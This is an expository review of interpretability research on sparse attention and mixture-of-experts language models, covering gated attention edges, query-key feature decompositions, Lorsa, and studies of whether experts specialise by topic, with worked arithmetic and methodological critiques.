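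According to *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), the second stage of training compares the selector with the main attention only on the tokens the selector chose. This comparison can't detect when the selector drops a useful token.

The selector also still has to score every earlier token. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that at 128,000 tokens this scoring takes two thirds of the time on the attention side of a layer. Neighboring layers also select strongly overlapping sets of tokens, and a set of 2,048 tokens shared by several layers is much too coarse to show what any one head is doing.

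### Training a model to read less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from a trained model and put a gate on every attention edge. An attention edge is one position reading from another in one head. The gate is either open or closed, and the head's own query and key determine the probability that it is open:

P(gate from i to j is open) = σ(q_i · k_j)

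output at i = Σ_j gate_ij · p_ij · v_j

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, p_ij is the usual softmax proportion, and v_j is the value vector at position j. Because the gate is exactly 0 or 1, a closed edge carries no information, whereas shrinking the softmax proportions would still let small amounts through many edges.

Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss at or below a target. An adjustable multiplier balances the two, increasing the pressure to close gates when the model predicts text better than the target requires and easing it when the model predicts worse. This avoids having to guess the right penalty in advance.

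| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Edges left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets, so the models got slightly worse at predicting text. OLMo largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test on longer texts, a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B found a hidden piece of information 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a dense version. Retraining on one H100 chip took seven days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo, so this is one of the few ways to build sparsity into a model of several billion parameters without a large budget.

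The remaining patterns are very sparse. The passages given to GPT-2 were 64 tokens long, so each head has 2,080 possible edges. If the percentage counts only those edges, an average head has about five open edges per passage. Top-k selection couldn't produce patterns this sparse, because even k = 1 gives every token an open edge in every head.

In a toy example of what they hope for, the researchers trained small transformers, with one attention head per layer, to add two-digit numbers. The ordinary model spread its attention over the whole sum. In the sparse model, each digit of the answer attended to the two digits being added in the first layer, and to the carry, only if there was one, in the second.

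### Smaller circuits for the same tasks

Draye and colleagues found circuits in the language models using pairs of similar prompts, only one of which leads to the right answer. They replaced each head's or edge's activation with its value on the other prompt and ranked the parts by how much this changed the model's preference for the right answer. Then they kept the highest-ranked parts, froze the rest, and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the preference.

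To continue a repeated string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed nine heads, while the original needed 61. Most of the nine had a clear pattern, with each token attending to one position a fixed distance back. On tasks such as choosing a later year or working out which of two people receives something, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

The number of edges in the circuits fell sharply, but by a smaller factor than in the whole model. GPT-2 kept about one edge in 455 and OLMo one in 227, so each task uses a larger share of the edges that remain. Many of the dense model's edges hardly mattered for these tasks, and removing them doesn't make the tasks simpler. The head counts are a better guide to how much simpler the circuits became. The test checks only whether the chosen parts are enough for the task. For each model, the researchers reported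 results for whichever replacement value, zero or the mean, gave smaller circuits.

Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to explain. An edge in such a graph can pass through dozens of heads, and the graph doesn't show which. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and examined ten graphs. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the effect of an average graph edge. Computing this for one graph took minutes instead of hours, because the computation could skip closed edges.

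In one example, the model completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80% of the effect of the "large" latents on the answer, compared with more than 40 heads in the dense model. All five moved information from "large" to the last position. Latents for opposites and size on the key side, and for quoted text on the query side, caused these heads to attend to "large".

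### What can pass a closed gate?

A closed gate blocks a position's value vector, but the position can still affect the head's output. Draye and colleagues compute the softmax over all positions and apply the gates afterward, without rescaling the remaining attention weights. A position with a closed gate therefore still takes a share of the total attention, which reduces the contributions of the other positions.

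How much it weakens it depends on the scores. In GPT-2, the softmax divides each product q · k by 8, but the gate uses the full product. Suppose one gate is open, with a product of 8, and the other 63 are closed:

| Product at each of the 63 closed positions | Chance that each gate opens | Proportion left for the open position |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.10 |
| −24 | Almost zero | 0.46 |
| −40 | Almost zero | 0.86 |

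The pattern of open gates is the same in all three rows, but the message from the open position is more than eight times as strong in the last row as in the first. A model could use this difference to carry information about tokens at closed positions. The counts of open edges don't include this influence. The attribution scores don't either, because they hold the softmax proportions fixed. One way to check whether a model does this would be to leave closed positions out of the softmax and see how much the predictions change.

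Some of the closed edges probably did very little anyway. Softmax proportions have to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to read must still attend somewhere, and many heads attend to the first token. In the original GPT-2, attention to the first token stayed high through the later layers. In the sparse version, it was close to zero from layer 5 onward, because a head can now close all its gates and add nothing. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a related result from earlier work, in which gates on a layer's output cut attention to the first token from 47% to under 5%. Removing these edges makes the patterns much easier to read, but we learn little from it about how complicated the useful computation was.

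### A reorganized model

Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads for two tasks in the dense and sparse versions of GPT-2 and found that only 40 to 50% were the same. The overlap for individual edges was 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. The researchers expected this because they wanted the model to reorganize its computation rather than preserve it. But a circuit found in the sparse model is therefore at best a guess about the original. Anyone who wants to understand a model already in use would have to replace it with the sparse version.

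The reorganization may also have moved some computation out of the attention patterns and into the value vectors and MLPs. Training changed both the attention layers and the MLPs in both models, but penalized only the number of open edges. In GPT-2, each edge can still carry a 64-number value vector, so one edge could combine information that used to arrive over several. The MLPs could prepare that information beforehand or unpack it afterward.

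In the "large" example, the attention pattern shows that five heads read from the word "large". According to the researchers, those heads then use their value and output matrices to turn the representation of "large" into one of "small". The pattern doesn't show this transformation, which is the step that answers the question.

There is no strong evidence that the MLPs became harder to understand. The transcoders for both versions of GPT-2 scored above 80% on a measure of how much of a graph's influence runs through latents instead of error nodes. This check is rather coarse, and counting the MLP neurons or latents that each task needs in the two models would test more directly whether some computation had moved into the MLPs.

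### A position is not a word

In an earlier paper, *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) reached a much less hopeful conclusion about sparse attention, but they asked a different question, whether attention weights point to the input words that influenced a decision. They trained small models to classify film reviews by sentiment and newsgroup posts by topic. Some models used softmax, and others used sparsemax, which can give a position a weight of exactly zero.

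The models attended to vectors that an encoder had computed from the text, and each vector could mix information from many words. To measure this mixing, the researchers calculated how evenly the input words influenced each vector, from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). The averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax. Sparse attention therefore narrowed down which vectors the model used, but not which words influenced them. On one set of film reviews, attention matched the measured importance of words less closely as it became sparser.

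They also claim that influence spread over more words as attention became sparser, but this is doubtful because, under their own definition of the sparsity setting, the correlations they report mean the opposite. They mention a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention did make explanations more useful, by a different measure.

These results don't contradict Draye and colleagues, who ask how many parts a computation needs and never claim that an open edge identifies an influential word. But the underlying problem affects any attention pattern, sparse or not. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "a real laugh", which makes no sense as a relation between words.

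The later head attended from "Ivory" to "a" because an earlier head had read "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written latents about Zambia at the position of "a". The later head seems to detect places that don't belong together, and it was responding to those Zambia latents. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. With other African countries, attention mostly stayed higher, with a median of 0.27. Making the attention pattern sparser would not help explain the edge from "Ivory" to "a".

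### Why a head attends where it does

To explain such an edge, we need to know what the head found at each end of it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this without changing the model. They train an SAE on the residual stream at each layer, so that the vectors at the query and key positions become sums of latents. Since an attention score is a product of these two vectors, it splits into one term for each pair of latents:

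score = Σ_{i,j} a_i b_j (f_i · W f_j) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Here a_i is the activation of latent i at the query position, b_j is the activation of latent j at the key position, f_i and f_j are the latents' directions, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the product in parentheses is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Parameter decomposition splits the score similarly, but it divides the weights instead of the vectors.

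The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of an attribution graph. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of attention layers, so they put latents at every layer to make each edge pass through only one attention layer. Unlike in a transcoder graph, the effects that pass through MLPs are therefore nonlinear, and they may hold only for the prompt at hand.

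With this method, the researchers returned to prompts that their earlier graphs hadn't explained. When Claude completes "Aunt" with "Sally", the important heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Removing the latents for aunts' and uncles' names from the key side of these heads stopped Claude from copying "Sally", and it suggested common aunt names instead. This required intervening on 3 to 10% of all heads. With the other heads' patterns frozen, fewer than half as many were enough, probably because those heads normally compensate when some stop attending.

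In the question about the end of World War II, the heads that select option B respond to the latents that mark correct answers. Suppressing these latents on option B and adding them to option A or C switched Claude's answer to that option, but error nodes obscured how Claude recognized 1945 as correct.

When Claude is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends from the color to "banana" if the two fit, and another set does so if they don't. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Claude doesn't seem to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing latents for yellow with latents for red on the query side changed Claude's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished right from wrong answers to sums such as 18 + 5.

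These interventions are good evidence for the explanations, but the explanations cover only part of how an attention pattern forms. A position with a score of 3 might receive nearly all of a head's attention or almost none, depending on the scores at other positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores too, but have no automatic way to find which ones mattered. Each score is also a sum of many terms. Even for the name "Aunt Mary Sue", several independent pairs of latents contributed to the same score.

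An explanation of individual edges may also fail to give a correct general rule. Luger and colleagues studied a head that connects the two tokens of a year, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776. The pairs of latents suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tested all of these years, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The same head also joins the parts of long words and connects line breaks, so even a complete rule for years would describe only one of the three behaviors they identified.

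### Replacing attention layers with sparse ones

An attention head that does several jobs resembles a polysemantic neuron, and researchers have tried the same remedy for both, which is to use a larger set of units with only a few active at a time. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a replacement, called Lorsa, for each attention layer to predict the layer's output from its input. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads, and its replacement has about 32,000, with 128 active on each token. Each new head writes along only one direction, so a single number describes its activity, as with an SAE latent.

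Sparsity here applies to which heads are active. An active head can still draw on every earlier position, so its attention pattern doesn't have to be sparse. The researchers split a head's activity into contributions from each position to see where it comes from.

On a smaller model, automated explanations of the new heads scored about as well as explanations of SAE latents. Lorsa did better in six of 24 comparisons and worse in three, with no clear difference in the rest. About a quarter of the new heads corresponded to work the original model had spread over several heads. In Llama, some of the new heads specialized in arithmetic. For 36 + 62, three heads passed on information about the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, one to final digits from 4 to 6, and one to final digits from 6 to 8, a combination that only 36 fits.

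Lorsa is better at showing what information moves between positions than why it moves. He et al. found that performance dropped when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, so they kept the original size and saved parameters by having groups of new heads share the same queries and keys. In Llama, 128 heads share each set, so the heads in a group can't have independent attention patterns. Most of the new heads were inactive, and Lorsa's errors resembled those of SAEs trained on the same layers, so both methods may be missing similar information.

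In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues avoided this difficulty by reusing the original attention patterns. Their multitoken transcoders move each latent between positions with a learned mixture of the existing heads' patterns. Limiting each latent to one head typically required two to four times as many active latents for the same error. They took this as evidence that models spread some attention computations over several heads. In 2026, however, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. Since the transcoders take the attention patterns as given, they can't explain them, and neither can dictionaries trained only on an attention layer's output.

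Jermyn and colleagues also tried to break down the attention patterns themselves into pairs of one-dimensional query and key features. About a thousand pairs provided nearly all the benefit, mostly by finding earlier repetitions of names, syllables or related words. Adding more pairs hardly helped, and in one setup the extra pairs mostly canceled each other out. The researchers suspected that a reasonable number of one-dimensional pairs might not be able to reproduce attention patterns, and moved on to pairs with more dimensions.

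In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) allow each component a few dimensions and find some interpretable components in large language models. Luger and colleagues think many units of attention might be manageable at two to six dimensions, but that others may need nearly as many as a whole head. If so, those units would be hard to interpret even if they read few positions.

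## Do mixture-of-experts models divide their work in ways people can follow?

One interpretability method replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active for each token. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models do something similar to the MLP, but their designers adopted this structure to save computation. If each expert still handled a recognizable topic or task, the list of experts that processed a token would show roughly what the model did with it.

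### How a router picks experts

A layer has N experts, E₁ to E_N, each usually a small MLP. For a token with stream vector x, the layer works as follows:

1. The router multiplies x by a weight matrix, s = W_r x, which gives one score per expert.
2. Softmax turns the scores into proportions g₁ to g_N.
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest proportions and skips the others.
4. Each chosen expert processes x, and the layer adds up the outputs in those proportions:

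y = Σ g_i E_i(x), summed over the chosen experts

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The proportions are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the layer runs only the first two experts. Many models rescale the chosen proportions to sum to one, which gives y = 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x).

*Mixture of Tokens* (2023) traces mixture-of-experts models to a 1991 design that mixed the outputs of all the experts. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues ran only the top few experts for each input and trained a model with over 100 billion parameters. By 2022, another team had reached 1.6 trillion parameters with one expert per token. If the number of experts used per token stays fixed, adding experts makes the model larger but keeps the computation per token about the same.

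Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others get too little training. Designers therefore usually add a load-balancing penalty to the loss. Chaudhari and colleagues give the standard version:

penalty = α N Σ f_i P_i

Here f_i is the fraction of inputs sent to expert i, P_i is the average share the router gives that expert before top-k selection, and α is a small constant such as 0.01. With four experts and k = 1, even use gives a penalty of α × 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 0.01. Sending every input to one expert with a share of 1 gives 0.04. The penalty doesn't depend on what the text means, so it favors even use whether or not the text divides evenly into topics.

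### Less superposition in toy models

Chaudhari and colleagues extended the toy models of superposition to mixture-of-experts models. They stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, either in one dense model or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model stored the most features per dimension, and the more experts a model had, the fewer it stored. Features in different experts don't share dimensions, so each feature interferes with fewer others. The researchers describe this as trading the compression of superposition for selection by the router.

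The dense model also had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap shrank with more experts. Part of the reduction in superposition therefore comes from storing fewer features.

Their measure divides by k, the number of experts active at once, but they describe the weighting of experts in two ways. Dividing by k is correct if they weighted each expert by how often it is used. If they weighted it by its average share of the output, the measure would fall as k rises even if nothing else changed, and k was 1, 2 and 5 in the three MoE models. Separate experiments with only one active expert also found less superposition, so the general result doesn't depend on which weighting they used.

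An MoE model can provably match a dense toy model without using any superposition, provided that only a few features are ever present together. The proof gives every possible combination of features its own expert. With five features present at a time, this takes 15,504 experts for 20 features and about 75 million for 100. Each expert would be easy to understand, but most of the difficulty would remain in the router, which would have to recognize the exact combination of features in the input.

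In the trained models, the division was much less tidy. Of 1,000 experts that started from ordinary random weights, 461 stored no feature cleanly, meaning without interference from other features, and 387 stored just one. Storing a feature cleanly doesn't guarantee that any single neuron is readable.

### One neuron per concept?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked at single neurons in six MoE language models and six dense ones. They used k-sparse probes, which try to detect a concept from at most k neurons (k no longer refers to experts here). Their 58 concepts covered parts of speech, LaTeX, code and simple text properties such as starting with a capital letter.

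For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. They trained probes on every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoE models, then reported the F1 score of the best layer or expert. F1 combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of positive examples found), and a perfect score is 1.

When the probes used a single neuron, the best expert often scored close to 1, while the best layer of a dense model with a similar number of active parameters scored clearly lower. The gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons. The total number of parameters can't explain the difference, because OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion.

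Models with sparser routing scored better. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of its 8 experts per token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128. Herbst and colleagues suggest that the industry's move toward more experts, with a smaller share of them active, is making models easier to interpret.

### What the router has already sorted

Herbst and colleagues probed each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it. They did this to measure how the expert represents its own inputs, and they acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. But this filtering makes the comparison with dense models hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron responds to closing brackets and to days of the week, and the router never sends days of the week to its expert. The neuron will look like a perfect bracket detector, whereas in a dense model it would receive both kinds of token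 and look polysemantic.

Filtering can also upset the balance between positive and negative examples. If 90% of the tokens sent to an expert are positive, a probe that labels every token positive has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.95. Unless the researchers restored the balance, picking the expert with the highest F1 would favor experts that receive mostly positive tokens from the router.

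The number of candidates also differs a lot. OLMoE has 1,024 experts containing about a million neurons, while OLMo-7B has 32 layers containing about 352,000. Qwen3 has 6,144 experts and Mixtral has 256. Sparser routing also sends fewer tokens to each expert, which makes its score noisier. If routing were even, a Qwen3 expert would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, and its probe would be scored on the quarter held out for testing, or about 78 tokens.

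If the researchers picked the best expert using the same test scores they reported, luck would raise those scores. A probe that is right 85% of the time has a standard error of about 4 percentage points on 78 tokens, and the best of a thousand such probes would typically score about 96%. On a dense layer's 1,250 test tokens, the standard error is 1 point, and the best of 36 layers would score about 87%. These estimates are rough because real probes differ in accuracy and aren't independent, but part of the trend with routing sparsity could come from how the probes were tested.

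Luck in picking an expert should also help probes that use many neurons, so the larger gap for single-neuron probes is some evidence that the neurons are cleaner. It isn't conclusive, because probes with more neurons score higher and have less room to improve. A better test would pick the expert on one set of tokens and measure it on another. It would also include tokens sent to other experts, counting the neuron as inactive on them.

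### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe each expert as a unit. They measured an expert's activity by the size of its contribution to the residual stream, g_i ‖E_i(x)‖. They gave a language model the 20 passages with the highest activity, along with the tokens the expert promoted there, and asked for a one-sentence label. A second model used the label to distinguish ten passages that activated the expert from ten that activated others.

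Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes LaTeX formatting commands. Another, in the second layer, handles chemical and biological suffixes such as "-amine". Some experts are very narrow, including one in Qwen3 for the administrative geography of Iran. The researchers conclude that experts specialize in small tasks rather than in broad subjects such as biology or in individual tokens.

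They then wrote new sentences meant to activate a labeled expert and make it promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so this shows little more than that the router chose the expert. That is still useful, because the router chose it consistently on matching sentences, and chance would give only one in eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router skipped it 80% of the time, less than the 87.5% expected with even routing.

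Labels based on an expert's strongest examples can miss much of what it does. For one OLMoE expert, 11 of its 20 strongest examples contained "i.e.", and its label described it as completing common abbreviations. The expert also completed "An" to "Answers" and "j" to "jungle", and it responded to file paths and web addresses. On the test passages, the expert was active whenever the label predicted it would be, but those predictions covered only 30% of the cases in which it was active.

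### Unrelated topics in one expert

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that it is normal for an expert to handle a mixture of topics. Text contains far more fine-grained topics than a layer has experts (typically 8 to 128), so many topics have to share an expert. The question is whether the topics that share an expert are related.

To find out, they used SAEs trained on the residual stream of gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. For each expert, they estimated how much each latent raises the expert's score relative to the cutoff for being chosen, and kept the 20 latents most specific to that expert. They then sorted short descriptions of the latents into about 50 topic clusters:

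| | Clusters covered by an expert's 20 latents |
|---|---|
| One coherent subject | 1 |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | 10.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 | 11.3 |
| Random choice among 50 equal clusters | 16.6 |

Random choice from only 15 clusters would give about 11.2, so these experts are a little more coherent than chance but far from specializing in a single subject. One expert responded to C preprocessor commands as well as herbs and spices, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

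The method probably overstates the mixing somewhat. It assigns each latent to at most one expert, so a latent for code that helps several experts counts for only one. It also clusters latents by what their descriptions mean, so an expert that closes brackets in code, mathematics and recipes would cover several clusters while doing one job. Lasy and colleagues leave open the possibility that experts group inputs that need similar processing, which is close to Herbst and colleagues' view.

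One proposed reason that a single expert handles unrelated topics is that those topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering much, as unrelated features can share neurons. Load balancing may also contribute, because a small training batch contains only a few subjects and the load-balancing penalty still pushes the router to spread them over all the experts. This second reason is less convincing for OLMoE, which trained on batches of 4 million tokens, unless the penalty applied to smaller parts of each batch.

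Lasy and colleagues also wrote descriptions of experts, but based them on examples from 45 latents each. Their scores were much lower than those Herbst and colleagues had reported, even for Herbst and colleagues' own method:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's 100 most common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues' labels | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

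The main reason is that the tests differ. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the passages are positive, as in the original study, but only 0.26 when 15% are, as here. Lasy and colleagues also didn't restrict the positive passages to the strongest examples. On gpt-oss-20b, predictions that an expert was active, based on their own descriptions, were right slightly less than half the time. Using more latents raised the score but made the descriptions longer. Going from 25 latents to 45 added only 0.03 to the score and about 90 tokens to a description.

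### Earlier disagreements about subjects

Mixtral's developers looked for experts that preferred certain sources of text, such as scientific papers or code, and found no obvious pattern by topic. Routing seemed to depend more on syntax. Lasy and colleagues repeated the test on gpt-oss-20b with 10 million tokens from 16 sources. A few experts strongly preferred one source, but for most, the share of tokens they received varied little from source to source.

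The OLMoE paper, by contrast, reported that text from different domains activated markedly different experts. Mixtral may be a special case because, according to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026), its developers probably made its experts from copies of one dense MLP, which could have left the experts unusually similar. The findings also conflict less than they seem to, because an expert can receive much more Spanish text than average and still process mostly other text.

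### The same experts in every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, make the stronger claim that a small "standing committee" of experts receives most of the routing weight in every subject. They ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains. In each layer, they found one to five experts that ranked near the top in nearly every domain. Together, these experts received up to 70.5% of the routing weight.

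That figure is less striking than it sounds, because it comes from a layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite where the committee has four members and the router picks six experts per token. If the six had equal weights, any four of them would receive 67% of the total weight. More importantly, the top experts were largely the same across domains. Two domains' sets of top experts had an average overlap of about 0.87, measured as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

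But the researchers normally recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions probably end similarly whatever their subject, so the overlap may partly reflect similar endings going to similar experts. This could also explain why a committee persists despite load balancing, which spreads all training tokens across the experts, not just the last token of each question.

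To check that the result didn't depend on the exam format, Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages. They again found small committees, but with mostly different members. In the 14 layers they report for both datasets, only 8 of the 32 committee members on MMLU were also on the web-text committee. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about one, so some experts recur, but the model doesn't use one fixed committee for all text.

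The committee members matter for answering questions. Blocking them in any one of the three layers the researchers highlight cut the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model often gave no answer. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't block an equal number of other experts for comparison, so we don't know whether that would have lowered accuracy as much.

They also found that words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" went to the same committee members in several domains, while technical terms were spread across many experts. This fits with how Mixtral appears to sort tokens by syntax, and with Herbst and colleagues' examples of grammatical experts.

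### Similar vectors go to similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain such patterns by the arithmetic of the router. A router only multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, so two tokens with nearly equal vectors get nearly equal scores. Their bound on the difference for tokens i and j is

‖W_r x_i − W_r x_j‖ ≤ ‖W_r Π‖ · ‖Π(x_i − x_j)‖ + remainder

where Π keeps only the directions along which the vectors vary most. The remainder is small if those directions account for most of the variation. The researchers checked the pattern in five models.

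Very different vectors can go to the same expert. Suppose expert 1's score is the first entry of the vector and expert 2's is the second. The vectors (5, 1) and (1, −5) are at right angles, but both go to expert 1 because the first entry is larger in each. Sharing an expert is therefore weak evidence that two inputs have anything in common.

The bound nearly restates the formula, but it implies that the division of labor depends on how earlier layers arrange their vectors. Nobody can therefore explain the division from the router alone, and understanding it is at least as hard as understanding the vectors themselves.

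Load balancing affects which parts of a token's vector influence routing. A component shared by every token's vector would favor the same experts every time. To keep expert use even, the router has to make that component raise every expert's score equally, which doesn't change the softmax output. In gpt-oss-20b, the router largely suppresses the main shared direction in deeper layers. The researchers saw no such effect in two models that balance their experts without a penalty.

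Their other experiments show how poorly routing can match a text's subject. They compared which experts handled most of the tokens in solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models. The experts overlapped by about 60% for solutions to the same problem by different models, which was no higher than for solutions to different problems by the same model. All of this text is mathematical reasoning, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about more distant subjects.

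In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, but the experts diverged once it began its answer. The researchers suspect that these layers were already preparing the model's standard opening for a reply, and the similarity shrank when they removed the formatting that marks a chat. This is another reason to be cautious about the standing committee, since a model prepares its reply at the last token of a question.

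### Clean neurons behind a mixed router

Both findings can be right, because Herbst and colleagues measured neurons inside an expert, while Lasy and colleagues measured what determines which tokens reach it. The expert for C preprocessor commands and spices, for example, could have one neuron that fires on "#include", another that fires on "cumin", and none that fires on both. Each neuron would pass a probing test, but no single subject would describe the expert. The interference argument predicts this arrangement, because topics that rarely appear together can use separate neurons in one expert with little interference.

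Some neurons may be easy to interpret only because the router limits which inputs reach them. The neuron in the earlier example responds to both closing brackets and days of the week, but it appears to respond only to brackets as long as no days of the week reach its expert. A full description would be "fires on closing brackets, given that the router chose this expert", and nobody can yet describe well when the router chooses it. If an unusual input brought a day of the week to this expert, the neuron would fire and the "closing brackets" label would be wrong.

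The router's formula is among the simplest in the network, with one dot product per expert, but the rule it implements is hard to describe in terms people use. Lasy and colleagues tried to predict which experts gpt-oss-20b chooses in layer 20. The average F1 was 0.79 when they used all 128 active latents, but 0.28 when they used only the strongest latent on each token. The choice therefore depends on many features at once.

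Tracking the choice of experts through the model would also take a lot of bookkeeping. There are about 4.4 billion ways to pick 8 experts out of 64, so recording which ones are active takes about 32 bits per layer, or about 510 bits per token over OLMoE's 16 layers. Lasy and colleagues suggest that these sets of experts, or the paths tokens take through successive layers, might be easier to interpret than single experts, but they haven't tested this.

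### Experts designed to be readable

Ordinary MoE experts are dense MLPs, so nearly all of a chosen expert's neurons are active. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, a design that activates fewer neurons in each expert. Its experts use ReLU, and its router favors the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons.

Running every expert to count its active neurons would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the number. It treats each expert's weights as random draws with a known average and spread, which gives an expected mean μ and standard deviation σ for the neurons' inputs. The expected number of active neurons is then D · Φ(μ/σ), where D is the number of neurons and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. With 2,048 neurons, an expert with μ/σ = −1 would have about 325 active,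 and one with −2 about 47, so the router would rank the second higher. The estimates closely tracked the real counts. People know this router's criterion in advance, but they can't tell from it which topics will satisfy it.

The researchers trained small models on records of chess games, where they could compare neurons with facts about the board. Coverage is the average F1 of the best neuron for each fact, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons recover the whole board. All the models used about the same number of parameters per token:

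| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary MoE, 2 of 8 experts active | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, two versions | 0.210 and 0.212 | 0.312 and 0.283 | 0.528 and 0.482 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |

Most of the gain in coverage came with the ordinary MoE, but that model also had four times as many neurons as the dense model from which to choose the best, and wider dense models also scored higher in preliminary tests. MoE-X's main advantage was in reconstruction, and nearly all of it came from ReLU. An ordinary router with ReLU experts scored 0.829, while the new router without ReLU scored 0.740. ReLU cut the average number of active neurons from nearly all 4,096 to about 166. In the dense model, however, ReLU slightly lowered both scores, so the benefit may depend on having many more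 neurons than are active.

MoE-X performed about as well as a standard MoE model. On ordinary web text, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for the standard MoE model and 22.8 for GPT-2 Small. The larger MoE-X reached 14.8, slightly better than the standard MoE model's 15.4. The MoE models used more parameters per token than GPT-2, so the standard MoE model is the fairer comparison.

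In a test with automatic descriptions, neurons in the smaller MoE-X scored about as well as the latents of an SAE trained on GPT-2. Because the neurons are the model's own units, they leave no reconstruction error, unlike the SAE's latents. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether people could predict which expert the router would choose.

### What very large numbers of experts change

If mixing results from having fewer experts than topics, adding experts should reduce it. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) tested this in image classifiers by removing one expert at a time and measuring which classes lost accuracy. Removing an expert with a single role would affect only one class. As the number of experts grew, the losses concentrated on fewer classes. Image classes are much simpler than the topics in ordinary text, though.

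Monet, a language model design by Park and colleagues, and PEER both use far more experts than usual. Lasy and colleagues cite Monet as evidence that routing becomes more interpretable with many experts. In the chess test, though, both designs did worse than an ordinary MoE with eight experts and the dense model. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is the shortcut these designs use to score so many experts. The experts are arranged in a grid, and each one's score combines a score for its row and a score for its column. A thousand rows and a thousand columns give a million experts from only 2,000 partial scores, but raising one row's score raises the scores of all thousand experts in it, so the router can't choose each expert independently. A small chess model built by the developers of a competing design is limited evidence about Monet as a language model.

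*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) makes each expert as small as possible, a rank-one matrix that writes along a single direction. The router compares the token with a stored vector for each expert, so researchers can read an expert's specialty from that vector. The paper calls these experts monosemantic by construction, but a single output direction doesn't guarantee a single meaning. When the researchers checked which words each expert's output promotes, only 15% of the experts specialized in one of ten categories, such as time, geography or finance.

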